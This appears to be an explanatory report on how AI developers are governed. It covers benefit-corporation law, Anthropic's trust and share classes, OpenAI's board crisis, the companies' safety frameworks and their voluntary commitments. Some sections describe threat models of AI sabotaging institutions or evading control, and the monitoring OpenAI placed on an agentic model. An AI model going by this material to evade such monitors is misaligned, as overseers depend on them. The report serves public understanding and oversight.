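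### Who can sue

Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the duty to balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if they make up less than 2%.

This difference is very large for a company of Anthropic's size. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

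- At that valuation, an unlisted Anthropic's stockholders would need 2% × $1.75 trillion = **$35 billion** of stock to sue.
- Now that it is listed, they need $2 million ÷ $83, or **about 24,100 shares** at the offer price.

Listing therefore cut the value of the required stake by a factor of 17,500. Before the listing, only a few of the largest investors could have qualified. Now 500 people could sue together if each held 49 shares, which cost about $4,100. The number of shares required falls as the share price rises.

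OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation held a much larger stake, but it has little reason to sue directors it can replace.

Easier access to court may change little, partly because courts apply the same deferential test however many shares a plaintiff owns. In a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must also generally have owned shares at the time of the disputed decision, so a campaign group couldn't buy $2 million of stock after an unsafe release and then bring such a suit over it.

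A stockholder who wins a lawsuit to make a company more cautious may reduce the value of their own shares. If the share price fell by 5%, a plaintiff group with $2 million of stock would lose $100,000, on top of its legal costs. Some employees and campaigners might accept that loss, but most investors wouldn't.

The lower threshold also helps investors who want Anthropic to give more weight to profit. Stockholders' financial interests are one of the three things directors must balance, so a hedge fund, for which $2 million is a small sum, could sue, claiming that Anthropic had given up too much profit for safety. The board would have the same protection against this suit, but defending it would still take time and money.

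The people whom the public benefit is meant to help can't sue to enforce it. Section 365(b) rules out any duty to them, and section 367, unlike charity law, gives no role to an attorney general. People harmed by a product have other claims. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI faces several wrongful death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. But the families in such cases have to prove their own injury, and can't sue the directors for weighing profit too heavily.

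No stockholder appears to have won a balancing suit in Delaware in the 13 years since the law took effect. This is only weak evidence that directors have balanced well, because few people could sue and fewer had a reason to. No PBC was listed on a stock exchange until 2017. So nobody knows how a court would treat a decision as large as releasing a dangerous AI model.

### How easily a company can drop the form

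A PBC can become an ordinary company by amending its certificate. Under Delaware's default rules, the board proposes the amendment and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it. Delaware used to make some of these changes harder. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) includes a section on the votes needed for certain amendments and mergers, but the section that now has that number covers only nonprofits.

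A company's charter can require more than a simple majority to drop PBC status. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) read the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been listed by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had yet to make an acquisition, and compared them with the charters of 340 ordinary companies of similar size and time on the market. Only four of the 19 PBCs had such a requirement. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger majority to change some other part of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause.

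None of the 19 made it easier for stockholders to sue over the mission. Dammann also found no statistically significant difference between PBCs and ordinary companies in their environmental, social and governance ratings. The study could easily have missed a modest difference because it included so few PBCs, and those ratings are a doubtful measure of an AI developer's conduct.

Dammann is more optimistic than one might expect from these numbers. Nine of the companies had shares with extra votes, which often keep founders in control and so protect the mission for as long as the founders believe in it. Twelve were certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental records, or had a subsidiary that was. Companies whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs also wrote stronger protections. He concludes that the form is still developing and that lawmakers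 should wait before tightening the rules. This advice is reasonable for companies that sell glasses or insurance, as two of the listed PBCs do, but less convincing for AI developers if, as Anthropic warned, their mistakes could be catastrophic.

xAI has already dropped the form. Musk's company began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the same all-purpose promise of a positive impact on society and the environment that appeared in some early Delaware charters. Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report and have an outsider assess its impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, reports that xAI ended this status in May 2024. The institute relies on research by LASST, a legal advocacy group.

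Hardly anyone noticed for about a year that xAI had dropped its public benefit status. Fortune (2025) still listed it as a public benefit corporation in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI told a court the same thing that month, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. A lawyer may have copied the claim from an earlier document by mistake. But if a company can drop the status without its customers, the press or apparently its own lawyers noticing, the status does little to hold it to a mission. The company has since merged into SpaceX, which renamed it SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI (Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

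### Freedom to refuse profitable harm

Defenders of the form value it mainly because it lets directors refuse deals that their duty to stockholders would otherwise oblige them to accept. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter in an ABC News article. He argued that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached that duty by turning it down, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have considered the effect on the forum as well as the price.

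Directors of ordinary corporations have more freedom in everyday decisions than this example suggests. Dammann points out that even scholars who think Delaware law puts stockholders first agree that boards have wide discretion. A board that wants to protect workers or customers usually only has to explain that this will benefit stockholders in the long run. Google, for example, was an ordinary corporation when it gave up Project Maven.

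The explanation fails when directors openly put something else first. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's founders had adopted to protect the site's community-minded culture from eBay, a minority owner. A PBC's directors would have had a much better case. PBC status therefore matters most when a company is for sale, or when its directors give up money for a purpose that will never earn it back. A hostile takeover of Anthropic is unlikely, however, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders control most of the votes a buyer would need.

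Critics reply that the form is only a label. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) summarizes the charge as "green wash", a thin disguise for ordinary profit-seeking. The missing reports and easy exits support this. But the form does have a legal effect, since it protects directors who turn down profitable but harmful business. It equally protects directors who accept such business after considering the harm.

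What Anthropic tells investors does not clearly show whether its directors would refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is partly a sales document, so it may understate what the board would do for safety. But a company that expected to give up a lot of revenue for safety would have good reason to warn investors.

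*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a study of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, proposes changing corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. This would make particular directors responsible for safety, which the duty to balance doesn't do. Their caution would still depend heavily on who appointed them and who could remove them.

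## Boards and trusts appointed to protect the mission

Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and can replace any who cost them too much money. A director who might lose the seat for delaying a product has a reason not to delay it. A few companies have therefore given power over the board to a mission guardian, a person or body meant to protect the mission rather than investors' returns. Guardians typically have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, so neither the share price nor pressure from shareholders should influence them much.

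OpenAI began as a charity, so the directors of its nonprofit choose the directors of the business. Anthropic did not begin as a charity but created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to protect its mission. It explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to balance investors' interests properly against the public benefit when the company's decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic".

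Trustees usually manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which is managed to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This means no one can sue as a beneficiary if a trustee neglects humanity's interests. The trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but the trustees are supposed to be independent of both.

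### Anthropic's five classes of stock

The trust's power comes from a class of stock called Class T. In 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors through this stock, and the number was due to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. The registration statement that Anthropic filed before its stock market listing in November 2026 describes Class T and four other classes.

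| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
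| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's trust now elects four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders can decide the general shareholder vote by themselves, and that vote elects the other three directors and settles most other shareholder questions. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

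The founders' 50.1% of the vote doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they would keep their votes even if they gave away 98%. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The founders lose this voting share once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

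The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the directors would also start to serve staggered three-year terms at that point. Staggered terms are an old defence against takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at a single annual meeting.

The trust's majority is weaker than its four of seven seats suggest. Zinner notes that one of the four has an additional approval requirement, so the trust can fill only three entirely as it likes. A vacancy can also remove the majority. The LessWrong writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie.

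Trustees have no direct say over products. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the registration statement gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the trust can stop company decisions, but it can probably do so only indirectly. If Anthropic planned to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they could ask the four directors to vote against it and replace any who refused.

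That would work only if the decision came to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement to bring it there (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The trust is entitled to advance notice of some major board actions, but management might treat a release as routine business. The trustees could then do little except choose different directors for future decisions.

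### Who can override the trust

Anthropic set up the trust with what it calls a failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it chose. Earlier reports put the threshold at 85% of voting power, but the rule was never just one percentage. In March 2026, an automated check by Longterm Wiki examined a different threshold, 75% for amending the arrangement. It found that until November 2024 this threshold applied to only one of two alternative routes, and that afterward it applied only to the founders' own voting stock.

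When loops examined Anthropic's certificate of incorporation shortly before the listing, it didn't contain the failsafe, the power to override the trust. The certificate allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust itself agreed, along with large majorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

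Readers can't assume the 85% figure applies to the listed company, whose votes work differently. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits an earlier report, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very hard to change because several parties have to agree. Neither Mowshowitz nor Stokel-Walker gives a percentage, and the exact threshold since the listing remains unclear.

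The founders' votes would still matter most under any rule that requires a majority of the general vote. Outside investors could not reach the threshold without them, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. If the rule required 85%, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

So the listing has probably made the trust safer from investors but no safer from the founders. That helps if the main danger is a hedge fund that wants faster releases. But if the founders want to release something reckless, the trustees would have to confront the people best able to abolish the trust.

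Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone who isn't bound by the mission. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions are a weak substitute for a shareholder bound by the mission, since the duty to balance that purpose against other interests leaves nearly everything to the directors' judgment.

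### What the trust has visibly done

The trust's public record consists almost entirely of appointments. It elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and, in April 2026, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing, so the trust's appointees have a definite role in safety, though neither man made his career in AI.

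The trustees also choose one another, by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that they had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. By late October he was no longer among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed. Those were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees were new when the company went public.

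Anthropic says the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but Lichtenberg's account of the four trustees' careers mentions none. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Experienced outsiders may be better than specialists at noticing that a chief executive is evading questions, but they are less likely to notice that a safety test was badly designed and would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them.

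The founders have some influence over who oversees them. They helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees must also notify a committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone, and Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

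Anthropic's trust does not appear to have removed a director or publicly opposed a company decision. When Zachary Robinson left the trust, he praised Anthropic's "leaders who care deeply about its mission", but Anthropic published the statement, and departing trustees seldom complain in such statements. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the trustees agreed with everything important that Anthropic did, changed some decisions in private, or achieved very little.

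### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board then had more authority than Anthropic's trustees have now. It controlled the for-profit business outright, chose its own members, and could dismiss Altman by a simple majority without asking Microsoft, the largest investor, or anyone else.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with less than a tenth of its staff. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal, and all but one of the directors soon left. Fan and Nguyen recount that he later rejoined the board.

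OpenAI's directors still had the legal power to keep Altman out, but they let him return because using it would have destroyed the company they controlled. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes his return to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to an irreplaceable labor force. The directors could have hired another chief executive, but they could not have replaced 700 people who knew how to build OpenAI's models. Many of those people also had a financial stake in his return.

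The reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. Other accounts give safety a larger role. If the review is right, the crisis was not directly a fight between safety and profit, but it is still a fair test of the board's power, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

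One crisis can't show that every guardian board would lose. The directors failed partly because of poor execution. They gave the staff very little explanation, and they might have kept more support if they had published their evidence and had a respected successor ready.

Anthropic's trust could face the same problem. In principle, the four directors it elects could vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, and employees who own stock and admire the founders could threaten to leave in response. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting together, without having to threaten to leave.

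### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

Most critics worry that guardians will do too little, because they face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff. Fried and Reiter (2026) agree, but argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians may also do too much. A company can encourage its chief executive to pursue profit by paying in shares, but it has no comparable way to pay a guardian for benefiting humanity. Guardians also answer to no owner, so they can pursue their own idea of the mission at great cost to investors and still set the mission back.

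Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. At the time, Unilever agreed to give the brand its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

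In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the brand would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they believed that selling there was inconsistent with its mission. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors got the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

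Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians hurt the investors and defeated their own purpose. They note that Unilever's chief executive resigned and that the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But the boycott wasn't the only cause, as Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after investors reacted badly to its attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

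Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly wiped out the investors and may have made the company less safe. Altman returned in a stronger position, and researchers they describe as among the most focused on safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competitors. The harm to investors is fairly clear, but the harm to the mission is less clear, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if its board had never acted. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, might also be more careful than OpenAI, or it might add another competitor to the race.

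Anthropic is the third company that Fried and Reiter compare. They call its failsafe a "kill switch" and argue that it makes a similar crisis much less likely, because trustees who know that stockholders can remove them will hesitate to take drastic action. If the trustees take it anyway, the stockholders can end the trust. OpenAI has no equivalent switch, and Fried and Reiter think its 2025 restructuring did little to change this because the nonprofit kept control. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy Anthropic's switch.

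Other companies controlled by mission bodies are poor comparisons for AI developers. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have no outside investors for those bodies to override. Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but their controlling bodies' missions mostly require the business to prosper. AI developers expect a much rarer kind of conflict, in which the mission might require them to give up their most profitable product.

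### Whether a removable guardian can guard

Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, because they fear removal. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch that predates the listing, makes this the main objection. It argues that Anthropic has not shown publicly that the trust could do anything "that stockholders don't like". On this view, Anthropic gets credit for a safeguard that would fail if anyone tried to use it.

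The objection goes slightly too far, because a guardian can be useful even if others can remove it. Suppose the trust's directors voted to hold back a model for three months. To reverse the decision, the founders might have to persuade employees, win a vote and explain to the press why the company was abolishing its own safety trust. They might decide that avoiding a short delay wasn't worth the trouble. These obstacles would be much less likely to deter them if the directors voted for a permanent halt, which would hurt the company far more than the bad publicity.

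The effect of the switch therefore depends heavily on its voting threshold. If a bare majority of shareholders could use it, trustees would be nearly as dependent on them as ordinary directors are, but requiring 95% of every class would make it nearly impossible to use, even against reckless trustees. A notice period could also help by giving the trustees time to make their case to staff and the public.

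Three companies are too few to settle whether letting investors dismiss the guardians prevents a crisis. Two of the three had a crisis, and Anthropic, the only one whose investors had this power according to Fried and Reiter, did not. If the power made no difference, each company would be equally likely to be the exception, so this pattern would still occur one time in three. Anthropic's trust was also only three years old in 2026, whereas Ben & Jerry's went about two decades without a public breakdown. Fried and Reiter's claim may also no longer hold, because they wrote in May 2026, before the founders' special share existed.

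The two failures may also support the opposite conclusion, that the guardians had too little power to carry out their decisions rather than too much. Fried and Reiter describe the guardians at both companies as fully insulated, yet both groups lost within about a year of the decision that started the fight, and at OpenAI within days. Taking away the formal right to remove the guardians did not protect them from people who controlled something they needed. Unilever could still supply the Israeli company, and OpenAI's staff could still leave.

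Guardians are probably useful for moderate interventions, such as asking questions, delaying a release or refusing to reappoint a weak director, but poor at winning an all-out fight. Dismissing a popular founder requires support from staff and suppliers, which no certificate of incorporation can provide. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies may do society little good, because competitors without guardians will take the business that the guarded companies give up. This is a strong argument against relying on guardians to slow an industry, but a weaker one against using them to stop a company from deploying a badly tested product.

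### Whether the structure makes any difference

A more pessimistic view is that commercial interests prevail however a company arranges its board. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, published by the AI Now Institute on the day Anthropic listed, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all promise to benefit humanity but have different legal structures. OpenAI has changed its structure twice. Lévesque describes these structures and examines whether they affected what the companies did.

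Lévesque concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of financial interest. The reason is that AI is so expensive to build that developers have to keep raising money however their boards are organized. In 2024 OpenAI's net margin was −134%, so it spent about $2.34 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque then considers ways to enforce the mission, which is a logical next step because rearranging the board again is unlikely to be enough if financial interest prevails under every structure.

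The word "any" is too strong. Google gave up Project Maven, and the chair of OpenAI's safety committee says the company delayed two models at the committee's request. But Google's decision arguably supports the study's main point, since Google had no guardian and later reversed its policy on weapons.

A comparison of three companies also can't isolate the effect of their structures. They differ in age, size, products and leadership, and Anthropic's founders might have behaved the same way without a trust. All three are leaders in an expensive industry, so a developer that gave up too much money for its mission would probably never have entered the sample. And outsiders hear about the profitable products companies launch much more often than about those they quietly abandon. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed"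 because companies have to disclose so little.

Anthropic's finances show how market pressure could bypass a trust. Google, Amazon and other partners hold non-voting shares, but suppliers also have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Anthropic owed $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from October 2026, and would owe this even if its directors withdrew its best model from sale.

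The listing has relieved some of that pressure for now. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the accompanying private share sale, which would cover those payments for about 20 months without any revenue. If the trust's directors approve a release during that time that they think is unsafe, they could hardly claim the company would otherwise have run out of money.

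## Safety rules that companies write for themselves

A director who wants to stop an unsafe release must first decide what counts as unsafe. Most leading AI developers have written rules for this, usually called safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangers that the developer tests for and describes what the developer will do if it finds them. These documents are the most detailed attempts so far to explain "safe" through instructions that staff can follow. But the developer writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them, and can change them.

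### One rule from start to finish

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers soon wrote similar documents. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, sets thresholds for four dangers: AI that helps people who have basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps well-funded teams design new ones, AI that could sabotage the institutions that rely on it, and AI that automates research.

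Automated research is a worry because AI could speed up its own development so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Suppose in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

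No fixed test determines whether a model has reached this point. The 2023 policy specified tests in advance, but Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for that to work, and in October 2024 it began to rely on a written argument instead. It has also struggled to define the threshold, which it revised in April and July 2026. The July version excludes cases where AI makes research dramatically faster but other obstacles slow it by the same amount. A critic could reasonably call that a large exception, since the AI would be just as capable.

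At the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue unconventional ways of securing its models against the world's best-resourced attackers, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and have an independent expert review its risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. The policy also recommends what every developer should be able to show at this level, for instance that even hackers backed by a leading state could not use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. These recommendations don't bind Anthropic, which says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

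Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. But if their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. That gives the trustees a more direct say than their power to choose directors does. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

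### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades control |
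| Test | Written argument in a risk report every three to six months | Capability tests during development and before release | "Early warning" tests meant to give notice before a model reaches a threshold |
| Response at the top threshold | Security and monitoring goals, with delay required only in some competitive situations | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety case before release |
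| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Internal Google councils |
| Who amends it | The board, after consulting the trust | OpenAI | Google |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the firmest rule of the three. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at the High level need strong safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what the safeguards for the Critical level should be.

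The frameworks differ in which dangers they cover. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its 2025 revision, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company's best-known refusal to release a model in 2026 came in April, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos because the model was so good at hacking.

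All three cover only part of what people normally mean by "safe". OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The individual deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI fall far below that level, and the company handles such harms under other policies.

Each framework also makes some allowance for competitors. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it doesn't add much to the overall risk. Google DeepMind presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. A developer may therefore follow its framework and still become less careful when its rivals do.

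### What OpenAI did when Astra came close to the limit

OpenAI had to consider its halt rule in August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level.

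OpenAI paused only the work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. By 18 August, OpenAI was pausing some of its frontier training, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

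Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on what "reaches" means. If the rule applies only once OpenAI has established that a model is Critical, the rule did not yet apply. If it applies as soon as OpenAI can't show that a model is below the limit, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI listed new controls in its August announcement but did not call them a Critical standard.

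The framework probably made OpenAI more careful, since the company cited it as the reason for the new controls, which were expensive. But the firmest rule in any of the three frameworks led to a partial pause, and within two weeks OpenAI was rewriting the document that contained the rule. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had predicted a problem of this kind, arguing that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

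### The White House commitments

Companies have also made safety promises to governments. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 16 companies.

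The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 scores, or 76%, and the whole group discussed the others.

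| Score | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%. (The paper lists 37% for Adobe, but its averages add up only if Adobe scored 50%.) The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored highest. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had well over a year to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

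Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic reported a programme to detect insider threats. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 53% on sharing information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average was about 53% across the four commitments on red-teaming, public reporting, research into societal risks and work on society's greatest challenges.

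Watermarking, which helps people recognize AI-generated images and sound, had the highest average score, at 92%. But half the companies didn't make models that produce images or sound, and most of those companies got full marks because they had nothing to watermark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero for protecting its weights, yet it might have good reason for secrecy, since details of its defences could help thieves. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

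The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would presumably have advertised that anyway. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could argue that it had promised very little. The low scores are therefore better evidence that the White House failed to ask for proof than that the companies broke their commitments.

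### Seoul and the 20% pledge

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below thresholds it had set itself. Four more companies signed later.

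Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. METR, which evaluates AI models and tracks these documents, counted 12 companies with one in 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none. Musk's xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. The promise not to build a model is much harder to check, and no company appears to have said publicly that it abandoned a model because of this promise.

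In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team created for this work. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

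OpenAI could argue that it had until July 2027 to meet the pledge, and that safety work elsewhere in the company counts. Nobody outside the company can test either argument, because OpenAI has not published how much computing power it had in July 2023 or how much it has since used for this research. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total, spread over four years.

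### How Anthropic gave up its stopping rule

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In October 2024 Anthropic reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

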